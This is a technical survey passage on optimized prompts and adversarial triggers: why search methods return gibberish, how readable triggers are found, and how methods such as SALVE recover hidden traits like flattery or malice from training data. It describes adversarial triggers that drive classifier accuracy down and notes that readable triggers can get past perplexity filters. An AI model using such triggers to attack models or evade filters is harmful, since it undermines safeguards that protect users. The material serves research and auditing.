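A search can return a readable trigger but rarely does. One explanation is that unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones and the loss does not distinguish between them. Another is that the best prompt depends on what else the model saw in training, which a person reading the prompt usually doesn't know. Both explanations could apply to the same trigger, but they lead to different predictions about whether readable triggers would work equally well and whether people could learn to read the unreadable ones.

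### Counting the strings

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token strings. If 30 tokens could plausibly continue a sentence at each point, $30^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$, of those strings would be fluent, which is about one in $10^{32}$. The figure of 30 is a guess, but even with 1,000 plausible continuations at each point, only about one string in $10^{17}$ would be fluent.

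If the strings that produce a target were spread evenly among all strings, a search would almost never return a fluent one. Even if only one string in $10^{30}$ worked, there would be $10^{17}$ working strings, which is more than the total number of fluent strings.

This is suggestive but not a proof, because working strings are not a random sample. Models learn from human writing, so a sensible request is far more likely to work than random tokens are. If fluent strings worked more than about $10^{32}$ times as often as the rest, they would make up most of the working ones. A ratio that large may be possible for a long exact target, since the chance that ten random tokens will produce a particular sentence could be extremely small.

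A search also doesn't pick evenly from the strings that work. It starts from one string and changes one token at a time, so the result depends mostly on which strings lie near its path. A ten-token string has about 500,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. If the string is fluent, the new token fits the words before it in only about 300 of these neighbours, and it fits the words on both sides in even fewer. A search that starts from a fluent sentence and always makes the swap that lowers the loss most will therefore usually break the grammar within a step or two, and repairing the grammar doesn't in itself lower the loss.

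### Random strings that work

There is direct evidence that working strings are common for easy targets. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied separators, the few tokens between a text and its label, such as "Answer:" in "This is a good movie. Answer: positive". For each task, they drew 160 strings of random tokens, tried each one on 64 labelled examples, and kept the best, without using gradients or altering any string. Over nine classification tasks, the winning strings were on average 10% more accurate, in relative terms, than "Answer:".

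When Llama 2 sorted news stories into four topics, very different separators gave the same accuracy. It labeled 59 of the 64 examples correctly with "The new text is the following:", with "00:57" and with "obligedтиеCirc song". A sample of 64 is too small to show that the three are exactly equally good.

Lu and colleagues also counted how often a string of random tokens beat "Answer:" on the news task. The share was 21% on Llama 2 Chat, 37% on GPT-2 Large, 66% on Llama 2 and 71% on GPT-2 XL. "Answer:" was easy to beat on this task, since GPT-2 XL sorted only 46.5% of the stories correctly with it. Over all nine tasks, an unselected random string did worse than "Answer:" on every model, for example 60.7% against 68.8% on Llama 2. Good random strings are still common enough for 160 draws to find one.

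Each prompt in these tests included a solved example that showed the model which labels to use, so the separator only had to influence which of a few answers the model chose. Making a model write an exact sentence is much harder, and strings that can do it must be far rarer.

The best-performing strings don't seem to be hidden instructions. On GPT-2 XL, "cancell BlakesteamappsGr" was the best separator for one set of film-review sentences, with 85.9% accuracy. On another such set, its accuracy was 43.8%, worse than guessing between two labels.

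### Evil twins

Garbled strings can also replace complete requests, as evil twins do. To find a twin, Melamed and colleagues have the model write 100 answers to the natural prompt $p^*$. They then search for the prompt that makes those same answers $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ most probable:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. They normally use it to fit a model's parameters to data, but here the model stays fixed and the prompt is fitted to the answers. It amounts to minimising the estimated KL divergence,

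$$\hat{d}_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\right]$$

because the first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on $p$. The search therefore needs only the answers, and never has to see the natural prompt.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's readable guess from the same answers, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. This means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the search's string and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. If the answer were 100 tokens long, each token would be on average about 4% less probable after the string and 15% less probable after the question.

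Melamed and colleagues describe the similarity between twins as provable. One of their reasons for using KL divergence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$TV \le \sqrt{KL/2}$$

With a divergence of 4.4, the inequality limits total variation to about 1.5. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing about the star-formation twin. The divergences are more useful for ranking prompts than for showing that two prompts are equivalent.

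Across 100 instructions for Vicuna-7B, the twins found by searches that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the natural prompt than the guess itself 92% of the time. This fell to 54% when the search started from arbitrary tokens, so the search did much better than GPT-4 only when it had a readable starting point.

The original prompt is readable and has zero divergence from itself, so for every twin there is at least one readable string with lower divergence. The searches returned garbled strings because they stopped at good strings they could reach, as the counting argument would lead us to expect.

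The loss also doesn't favour English. The twin for "Name two ways to aerate soil." contains "két waysierno", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". A twin for a question about the problems of using AI includes the Danish word for "will" ("vil") and most of the Russian word for "which". Some of the apparent gibberish is a mixture of languages that the model can process but most readers can't.

### Soft prompts that spell out the wrong task

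The gap between how a prompt reads and what it does can be extreme for soft prompts. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues hypothesized in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that for any model, task and text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text and which solves the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length.

They tested this on GPT-2 Large with five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were sentences from the Pile. For each combination of task and text, they trained a soft prompt $p$ to minimise

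$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the ordinary task loss, $e$ holds the embeddings of the unrelated text, and $L$ is the text's length in tokens. The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. The last column of the table gives the word overlap between the text and the soft prompt's nearest tokens.

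| Task | Accuracy of a free soft prompt | Accuracy when tied to an unrelated text | Overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A language model sorted news stories into topics with 89.2% accuracy using a soft prompt that read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another soft prompt read as a line of computer code, and it worked about as well as an unconstrained soft prompt for rating film reviews.

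Khashabi and colleagues then trained soft prompts to lie close to correct descriptions of each task. Accuracy fell by a relative 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts, so being close to a true description did not help. In a few cases where a soft prompt's nearest tokens differed from the target text by one word, the new word hinted at the task. For example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep" in a prompt for rating reviews.

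This is possible because each token is the nearest one to a region of vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. It seems to be easier with larger models. On the two-label film reviews, tying the prompt to a text lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 and only 0.2% on the largest. Very short prompts left too little room for this, and the overlap fell below 60% with four tokens.

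A prompt made of real tokens lacks this freedom because each token has only one embedding. Someone who types an instruction about combining facts gets the model's usual response to it. On GPT-2 Large, a soft prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 adjustable numbers, while a choice of 14 tokens conveys at most about 219 bits. Waywardness therefore explains why a soft prompt's nearest tokens are a poor guide to what it does, but it can't directly explain why a search over real tokens returns gibberish.

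The weaker conclusion that a prompt can reach a low loss without describing its task does carry over to real tokens. Batorski and colleagues found readable prompts about tone and persona that show this, although these prompts only improved performance on tasks the models could already do fairly well.

### Steering a coin predictor

If many strings work and the search returns whichever it reaches, the particular string is mostly an accident. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied cases in which there is a good reason the best prompt looks wrong. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. An ideal predictor uses the first few flips to estimate which coin produced the sequence, then predicts the rest accordingly.

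A prompt is a run of flips placed before the ones to be predicted. Suppose someone wants the predictor to behave like the 70% coin. The natural choice would be a prompt with about 70% heads, but the best prompt is all heads. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that the ideal predictor gives to the 70% coin, known as its belief in that coin, is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{h} \left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{t}}$$

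Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, and each tail divides them by about 2.7. If $w$ is the resulting probability that the coin is the 70% one, the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is $0.7w + 0.2(1 - w)$.

| Prompt | Share of heads | Belief in the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 100% | 0.998 | 0.699 |
| Four heads, one tail | 80% | 0.983 | 0.691 |
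| Three heads, two tails | 60% | 0.858 | 0.629 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 70% | 0.997 | 0.699 |

The best five-flip prompt is five heads, which is not typical of the target because a 70% coin would produce it only about 17% of the time. A ten-flip prompt with seven heads matches the target's rate exactly, but it produces slightly less belief in the target than five heads does, even though it is twice as long.

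The prompt is evidence about which coin produced it, and how strong that evidence is depends on the other coin. If the other coin landed heads 95% of the time instead of 20%, the 70% coin would be six times as likely as the other to produce a tail. The best prompt for getting 70% heads would then be all tails instead of all heads. Explaining either prompt requires knowing both the target and which coins were in the training data.

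Wenliang and colleagues also give a more general account of what makes a good set of prompts for behaviours that occur in the training data. The best choice of prompts $s$ for outputs $x$ maximises

$$MI(s; x) - \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ KL\left( p^{\nu}(x \mid s) \,\|\, p(x \mid s) \right) \right]$$

The first term, the mutual information, measures how well the prompts distinguish the outputs the user wants. The second penalizes any gap between the outputs the user intends with a prompt, $p^{\nu}(x \mid s)$, and those the model gives, $p(x \mid s)$. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that people consider only the first term when they write prompts, because the penalty depends on training data they haven't seen. Neither term rewards a prompt for resembling the output or for reading like ordinary text.

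### When the best prompt looks sensible

The best prompt can look just like the target when the training data are evenly spread. In one example, a predictor is trained on coins that cover every possible bias equally, then prompted with up to ten flips to predict the next ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best prompt is seven heads and three tails. If tail-heavy coins are more common in training, the best prompt becomes eight heads and two tails, because it has to offset the predictor's leaning towards tails.

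The best prompts can look odd again when the target is missing from the training data. With the original two coins, suppose the aim is to make the predictor expect 60% heads on a single flip. If the prompt can have at most nine flips, two heads and a tail work best. If it can have ten, five heads and five tails work slightly better, even though only half of those flips are heads. The length of the best prompt can also jump as the limit rises. Wenliang and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier studies may have found short prompts to work best partly because they searched too few longer ones.

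An even spread of training data doesn't always help. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on records of players choosing between two slot machines, with skill ranging evenly from random choice to expert play. Each prompt was a record of eight plays, after which the network played 300 rounds on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who explored very little and kept choosing the machine that paid out. The network played better after these prompts than after records of real experts, which had to be about four times as long to have the same effect. This may be because sticking with a clearly better machine is strong evidence of skill, while good exploration can look like random play.

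### Flat losses and unstable winners

In the two-coin experiment, many prompts were almost as good as the best one. A prompt of five heads gives a predicted chance of heads of 0.699 and four heads gives 0.697, so a little noise can change which prompt scores best. Suppose a search scores prompts on ten single flips of the 70% coin. About one time in five, exactly six flips will be heads. The prompt with the lowest loss on that sample is two heads and a tail, which gives a predicted chance of 0.61.

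Wenliang and colleagues tested every possible prompt up to the length limit, so a poor search can't explain the unstable results. More examples did not always improve the chance of finding the true best prompt, and the proportion of heads in the winning prompts varied quite a lot across networks and samples. If one of these prompts had two tails, the reason might lie only in the sample used to find it.

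The researchers then looked for similar patterns in real language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, on film reviews, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts. They wanted prompts that helped the model predict positive reviews, and others that helped it predict negative ones. On Gemma-3, the best prompts matched the sentiment of the reviews, such as "An easy 10 out of 10." for positive reviews and "Hooey." for negative ones. On GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both kinds of review.

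The best prompts averaged about three words, and it took about 1,700 reviews to have even a 50% chance of finding one of them. Studies of prompt optimisation commonly use about 200 examples, so many published prompts may have scored best partly by luck. But because Gemini wrote all the candidates in ordinary English, this experiment couldn't show whether a garbled prompt would have done better.

The coin experiments have a similar gap. Anyone can understand an unusual run of heads after hearing about the other coin, but nobody has given a comparable explanation for a string such as "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Wenliang and colleagues stress that coin flips drastically simplify language, and their theory leaves out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions.

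### Would readable triggers work as well?

If the counting explanation is right, readable triggers should perform almost as well as unreadable ones. With so many working strings, some should be readable, although finding them may take much more computation. If the training data determine the best prompt, requiring readability should reduce performance more, because it rules out strong evidence that looks unnatural. The slot-machine result suggests that a natural-looking prompt may need more tokens to achieve the same effect.

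Requiring fluent prompts seems to barely reduce performance on easy classification tasks. Lu and colleagues tested both random tokens and phrases that a language model had written without seeing the task, such as "In December, I". Before selection, the phrases beat "Answer:" on the news task 31% of the time on average, compared with 49% for random tokens. But after the researchers chose the best of 160, the two kinds differed by only 0.5% in relative terms across all the tasks. The winning phrases were fluent English, though reading them did not reveal why they worked.

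The evidence from evil twins is harder to interpret. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unlikely text, the resulting prompt was worse than the ordinary twin 70% of the time. But the natural prompt was better than either, so the penalty must have made the search worse at finding good strings. The result doesn't show that good readable strings are scarce. Because the natural prompt is both readable and perfect, training data can't be the main reason twins are garbled, though it could still matter for tasks such as retrieving facts, where nobody knows the best prompt.

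### Would the training data make triggers readable?

People who know the training data can already understand some triggers, such as the word "nobody" that Wallace and colleagues found. That case resembles the coins because the word is strong evidence for one of three labels.

Longer triggers have been harder to explain, even for Melamed and colleagues, who had the full training text of their small story model. The twin of the natural prompt "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." begins "Timothy telling None display colours page" and ends "mitten show puzzle!" Words like "display", "colours" and "show" are obviously connected to the picture, but the twin's three most influential tokens are the exclamation mark, "Timothy" and "Pete".

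This doesn't settle the question, because the researchers used the stories only to count how often each token occurs. To explain the twin the way the coin prompts were explained, someone would need to know which kinds of story the model distinguishes and how strongly each word indicates one kind over another. If the counting explanation is right, even that could show only why this string works, not why the search returned it instead of one of the many others.

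Wenliang and colleagues suggest training language models on data whose hidden factors the researchers control. Such models would allow a direct test of whether training data shape the triggers. Someone could train two small models on the same target stories, mix a different kind of other stories into each, and search each model several times for a trigger that produces the target. If the training data shape the triggers, the two models' triggers should differ in a way that can be predicted from the other stories, just as the best coin prompt changes from heads to tails. If the strings are mostly accidents, triggers from the two models should differ no more than triggers from repeated searches on one of them.

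## Searching for triggers people can read

A search returns readable triggers only if its method favours them. The mildest way to favour them is to penalise unlikely text, and the strongest is to have a language model write every candidate. Each choice changes which strings the search can reach, and therefore how well the trigger works.

### Penalties and restricted vocabularies

Melamed and colleagues tried two simple remedies on their evil twins. The first adds a penalty for prompts that the model finds improbable:

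$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p) - \gamma \log P(p)$$

A larger $\gamma$ pushes the search harder towards ordinary text, and they used 0.05. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\gamma$, presumably by mistake, since that would reward improbable prompts.) The second remedy restricts the vocabulary. They ran a collection of English text through the model's tokeniser and blocked every token that never appeared, about 15,000 of the 32,000.

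The table shows how often, across 100 prompts, each search came closer to the natural prompt than three alternatives did. All the searches in the first column started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt.

| Search | Closer than GPT-4's guess | Closer than a search from arbitrary tokens | Closer than the unconstrained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 92% | 90% | – |
| Fluency penalty | 81% | 69% | 30% |
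| Restricted vocabulary | 94% | 92% | 56% |

The penalty made the twins worse, though they still usually beat GPT-4's fluent guess. Restricting the vocabulary did not measurably worsen them, since 56 wins in 100 could easily be chance.

Neither remedy produced prompts that people can easily read. For the question "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search with the penalty returned "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used", and the search with the restricted vocabulary returned ". enk Years first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws". Restricting the vocabulary removes foreign alphabets, but pieces of English words can still combine into nonsense.

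It is hard to tell which method is better from single examples like these, because each search started from a guess picked separately at random from five that GPT-4 made. Here the search with the penalty started at a KL divergence of 6.3 and reached 0.7, while the unconstrained search started at 28.3 and reached 4.4.

### Drawing triggers from a text generator

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, limited the search to phrases that a text generator can produce. Their generator, which they had trained on a large collection of English sentences, turns a vector of random numbers $n$ into a short phrase. The search adjusts this vector instead of swapping tokens:

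$$n_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left[\, n_t + \eta \nabla_{n} \mathcal{L} \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, so each step of size $\eta$ makes the classifier more wrong. $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ pulls the vector back whenever it moves further than $\epsilon$ from its starting point, because the generator produces poor text from unusual vectors. The researchers ran the search from 256 starting points and picked a trigger that gave low classifier accuracy and had a low loss under GPT-2, a sign of fluent text.

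The next table compares their eight-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' 2019 method. The figures are the classifiers' accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger trigger.

| Inputs | No trigger | Trigger from the generator | Trigger from the 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
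| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The readable triggers were never stronger, and the gap was largest on positive reviews. They also worked to some extent on other models. Triggers found on a small recurrent network lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews and 14 on positive ones.

Paid raters who compared the two kinds of trigger side by side chose the generator's as more natural 78% of the time and the older method's 11%. When raters saw a trigger and its input as a single text, they called the text natural 44% of the time with the generator's triggers, 23% with the older ones, and 83% when the text was unaltered. By that measure, the generator closed about a third of the gap between the older triggers and unaltered text. GPT-2's loss was also lower on the new triggers, but the researchers had used that loss to choose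 them.

A trigger that makes sense can also change which answer is correct. The trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which describes something bad without using an obvious opinion word. The trigger for neutral pairs began "the man drowned in hospital", and a hypothesis that starts with those words may contradict its premise. The raters judged only naturalness, so the study doesn't show how many of the classifiers' new answers a person would call mistakes.

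### Sampling with a fluency term

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, wanted many readable prompts for each task so that they could look for what the good ones had in common. Their method, FluentPrompt, follows the gradient of a combined loss and adds random noise at every step:

$$e^{i} = \text{Proj}\left[\, e^{i-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{E}(e^{i-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\; z \,\right]$$

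Here $e^i$ is the prompt's sequence of embeddings after step $i$, and $\text{Proj}$ replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. The combined loss $\mathcal{E}$ is a weighted sum of the task loss and the prompt's negative log-probability. The noise $z$ shrinks as $\beta_i$ falls, so the search explores more widely in early steps than in later ones. Removing the noise hardly changed accuracy but made the prompts less varied.

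The researchers tested five-token prompts on GPT-2 Large.

| Task | No prompt | Best gibberish prompt | Fluent prompt | Perplexity of the fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% | 87.5% (Kubrick, "The Shining) | 13 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.8% | 82.2% | 83.1% (scathing.) | 5 |
| News topics | 49.7% | 69.3% | 71.1% (netflix/genre/netflix) | 281 |

The gibberish prompts had perplexities above 100,000, so these examples suggest that prompts can be made fluent with almost no loss in performance. The baseline was weak, though, because, like the one Wen and colleagues used, it left out *AutoPrompt*'s candidate testing.

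With ten-token prompts, adding the fluency term even raised average accuracy, by 1.3 points on film reviews, 1.9 on news and 11.1 on Amazon reviews. The researchers tried five weights for the term and reported the best, which gave the fluent prompts more chances to score well. The best weight was also the smallest, and the prompts it produced for film reviews had a typical perplexity of about 19,000, far below the roughly 940,000 without the term but still far above that of ordinary English. The Kubrick prompt is more readable than what the method usually returned at its most accurate setting.

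### Treating readability as a prior

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that a search for the prompt that makes an answer most likely is solving the wrong problem. If the goal is to work out which question someone probably asked, the search should also consider how likely anyone is to ask it. Bayes' rule combines the two for a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\, P(q)$$

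The posterior, on the left, is the probability of the question given the answer. The likelihood, $P(a \mid q)$, is the probability of the answer given the question, and an ordinary search uses only this term. The prior, $P(q)$, is the probability the model assigns to the question as a piece of text.

Suppose the answer is "Paris" and there are two candidate prompts, with invented numbers.

| Prompt | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
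|---|---|---|---|
| "capitale Eiffel (( Seine" | 0.9 | $10^{-24}$ | $9 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| "what is the capital of france" | 0.6 | $10^{-10}$ | $6 \times 10^{-11}$ |

An ordinary search picks the first prompt because 0.9 is more than 0.6. With the prior included, the second prompt scores nearly $10^{14}$ times higher than the first.

A high prior can also rank a prompt first even if it rarely produces the answer. If a vague question such as "who is it" had a prior of $10^{-5}$ and led to "Paris" only once in 100,000 tries, its product would be $10^{-10}$, higher than either of the others. This is mainly a risk with short answers, which don't provide enough evidence to outweigh a large difference in the prior.

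The negative logarithm of the product is a loss plus a fluency penalty, so the idea is closely related to the penalty in the evil-twins experiments. With 100 sampled answers, Bayes' rule corresponds to $\gamma = 1/100$. Melamed and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.05$, which gave the prior five times the weight it has under Bayes' rule.

What Nando Tezoh and colleagues changed most was the search. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from the posterior instead of looking for its peak. At each step, it proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token, and accepts the new question $q'$ with probability

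$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a \mid q')\,P(q')\;Q(q \mid q')}{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)\;Q(q' \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $Q(q' \mid q)$ is the chance of proposing $q'$ from $q$. Apart from the correction for $Q$, the algorithm always accepts a more probable question and accepts one that is a tenth as probable about one time in ten. It can therefore leave a string that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. To get a starting question, the researchers trained a second model on text in reverse order, so that it could generate a question from an answer that might have come after it.

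They tested the method on 371 question-and-answer pairs with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. The sampled questions were more fluent than those from three other search methods, but the model was slightly less confident of the target answer than with the original questions. A language model used as a judge chose the sampled question in 329 of the 371 cases. It chose the question from greedy coordinate gradient in 13 cases, from the same search with a fluency penalty in 6, and from PEZ in 23.

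That margin exaggerates the advantage of sampling, because the competing methods started from random tokens. When the search with the penalty started from the reverse model's question instead, its fluency and confidence were broadly close to the sampler's. The judge's instructions also listed naturalness and non-English characters as things to consider, which put gibberish at a disadvantage.

The sampler may also stay close to its starting question. It accepted only about 2% of its proposals, which the researchers take as a sign that it started in a good region. The low rate could also mean that the final question depends heavily on the one the reverse model supplied.

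Some of the prompts the sampler found read well but don't match the original. In place of "what were the 2 sides in ww1 called", it returned "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", which apparently led the model to answer "France". For Roger Federer, it replaced a question about Wimbledon titles with one about an award for the best men's player. Both questions lead to Federer, so no method could determine from the answer alone which one someone had asked.

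### Letting a language model revise the prompt

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used a language model to search for prompts. Their method, ProTeGi, starts from a written instruction and needs only the model's outputs. Each of its six rounds works as follows.

1. Run the current prompt on 64 examples and collect the errors.
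2. Show the model four errors at a time and ask what is wrong with the prompt.
3. Ask the model to edit the prompt to fix each fault, then to paraphrase the results.
4. Test the new prompts on small random samples, giving more tests to the promising ones, and keep the best four.

The researchers call the criticism in step 2 a textual gradient, because it is meant to guide changes that improve the prompt, as a numerical gradient guides changes that lower the loss. They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm in Arabic and identifying false political statements. It improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. It also did 3.9% better than a search that only paraphrased prompts.

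Each test set had just 150 examples, and the reported score appears to be the best among the four final prompts. Some of the gain over a single starting prompt could therefore come from having four attempts.

Every candidate is readable, and each edit comes with a stated reason. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether those reasons explain the improvement. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they told the model that wrong answers were correct, such as the true result plus a random number.

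The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy from false answers, which should have pushed the prompt in a bad direction if the criticism worked like a gradient. Asking for a new prompt in one step also did about as well as the full chain of criticism and editing, except on the logic puzzles, where the chain did better in runs that kept each new prompt without testing it.

Melcer and colleagues think the revisions help mostly by clarifying the answer's format and giving general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or stay within the length limit. This would explain why leaving out the answers did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles, since even a wrong answer shows the expected format.

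The study can't rule out smaller effects. With 30 runs per setting, it had about a 79% chance of detecting a large drop in accuracy. In the settings that tested candidate prompts before keeping them, it had only five runs and a 12% chance.

### Is a readable trigger an understood one?

A fluent trigger may contain no reason for why it works, and any reason it does contain can be wrong. The trigger 'Kubrick, "The Shining', for example, contains no request to judge a review. Shi and colleagues found no prompt that described its task, possibly because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions.

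They did find two properties that effective prompts share. The first is that the prompts relate to the topic of the task. They had GPT-3 continue the ten best prompts for film reviews and ten random sentences, then counted words such as "film" and "director". The prompts and their continuations contained 23.4 such words on average, compared with 1.3 for the random sentences.

The second is balance between the possible answers. GPT-2 may lean towards "positive" before it has read any review, and a prompt like "disappointing." can offset this. To measure this lean, the researchers gave the model a neutral text, "This is a movie review", and calculated the entropy of its answer, which is highest when the labels are equally likely. Across all the prompts they found, those with higher entropy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for Amazon reviews and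 0.43 for news.

Shi and colleagues then used the two properties to find new prompts without labelled examples, by searching for text that fitted the reviews and balanced the answers. The resulting prompts scored 88.2% on film reviews, 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 68.0% on news, better in each case than an existing method that directly corrects for the model's leaning. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are, because Shi and colleagues used it to build prompts that worked. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test when they chose effective triggers from word counts alone.

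People can partly understand why the Kubrick prompt works, but they could not have learned this just by reading it. It probably works because it sets the subject and evens out the answers, which has little to do with what it means to a reader, a fragment about a horror film.

A practical way to test whether a trigger's apparent meaning matters is to write down the results that meaning would lead you to expect before running the model again. If the meaning matters, a paraphrase should work about as well, and reversing the meaning should reverse or remove the effect. If only the topic matters, other phrases about films should work equally well. Shi and colleagues' examples suggest that only the topic matters, since 'Paramount, "The Shining' scored 86.8%.

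### Recovering a prompt from training data

Auditors may want to use readable prompts to learn what a set of training data will teach a model, even when nothing in the data looks suspicious. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies one such case. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) tells a model to love cats, and the model then writes thousands of number sequences. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, can start to name cats as its favourite animal. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

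The auditor tries to find the system prompt that makes the data most probable. As in the search for evil twins, this amounts to minimising a KL divergence, so the true prompt has the lowest expected loss. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt matches it exactly, though a garbled string can still come close.

The SALVE method first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data. It then puts the soft prompt where the system prompt would go and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model often replies with something generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, scores all 64 by how well they predict the data, and keeps the best four.

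Khashabi and colleagues showed that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt can describe an unrelated task. Asking the model to describe the soft prompt avoids this problem. The model's description could also be wrong, but SALVE scores it as ordinary text, without the soft prompt.

The researchers made datasets for four animals with Qwen2.5-7B and ran each method five times on each dataset. The last column shows how often a model given the recovered prompt named the animal as its favourite.

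| Prompt | Loss on new data | Runs that named the animal | Model's preference for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| The same with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO, in which a language model proposes prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
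| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |

Greedy coordinate gradient found gibberish that achieved almost half of the possible reduction in loss but barely affected the preference. The gibberish made the numbers easier to predict in a way that had little to do with cats. SALVE's prompts were readable and still fitted the data better than the gibberish did, but adding a fluency penalty to the token search removed nearly all of its reduction in loss.

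String matching is enough to score an animal's name, but not a broader trait. In another experiment, the researchers used data chosen to make a model flattering or malicious. Other researchers' method had selected this data from ordinary examples of preferred and rejected replies. One language model read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training might change behaviour. A second model checked whether any prediction matched the trait, and the score was the share of ten repeats in which at least one did.

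With five guesses, a vague prompt has several chances to succeed. As a control, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on random samples of the same preference data, and it almost always returned generic prompts with scores near zero. On the selected data, at least one of three runs scored highly for almost every model. Single runs were less reliable, and some prompts for the flattery data scored 0 or 0.1.

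A prompt can score highly even if part of it is false. In one prompt recovered from the flattery data, the speaker promised only compliments, then claimed to be very judgemental about carbohydrates, though nothing in the selection was about food.

SALVE was also less reliable when the researchers created the animal preference by changing the first model's activations instead of its prompt. In about a third of those runs, it evaluated a text that named the animal but discarded it for one that fitted the data better, so the best-fitting text is not always the one an auditor needs.

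SALVE recovers a fact about how someone made the data, which may differ from what a model learns from it. It found the animal in datasets that hardly changed the two Llama models the researchers fine-tuned on them. The warning was still useful, because those models picked up the preference when the researchers changed the training method. All the datasets were built to contain a hidden trait, so it is unknown how often SALVE would raise false alarms on real training data.

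### Choosing a search

A search for readable triggers is better for explaining a model's behaviour or auditing its training, because it produces a claim that someone can test. The auditor should run the search several times, repeat it on comparable data without the suspected trait, and have someone who doesn't know the trait judge the results. The auditor should put little trust in a detail that appears in only one run, like the carbohydrates.

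A search for how badly a model can fail should be free to use any string. In Song and colleagues' experiment, readable triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews only to 27%, but other strings could lower it to 15.5% or below. It still makes sense to include some readable starting points, because unconstrained searches often stop at strings that are less effective than a readable one. Readable triggers also need separate testing if the model's main protection is a filter that blocks text with high perplexity.

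## Measuring how sensitive a model is to its prompt

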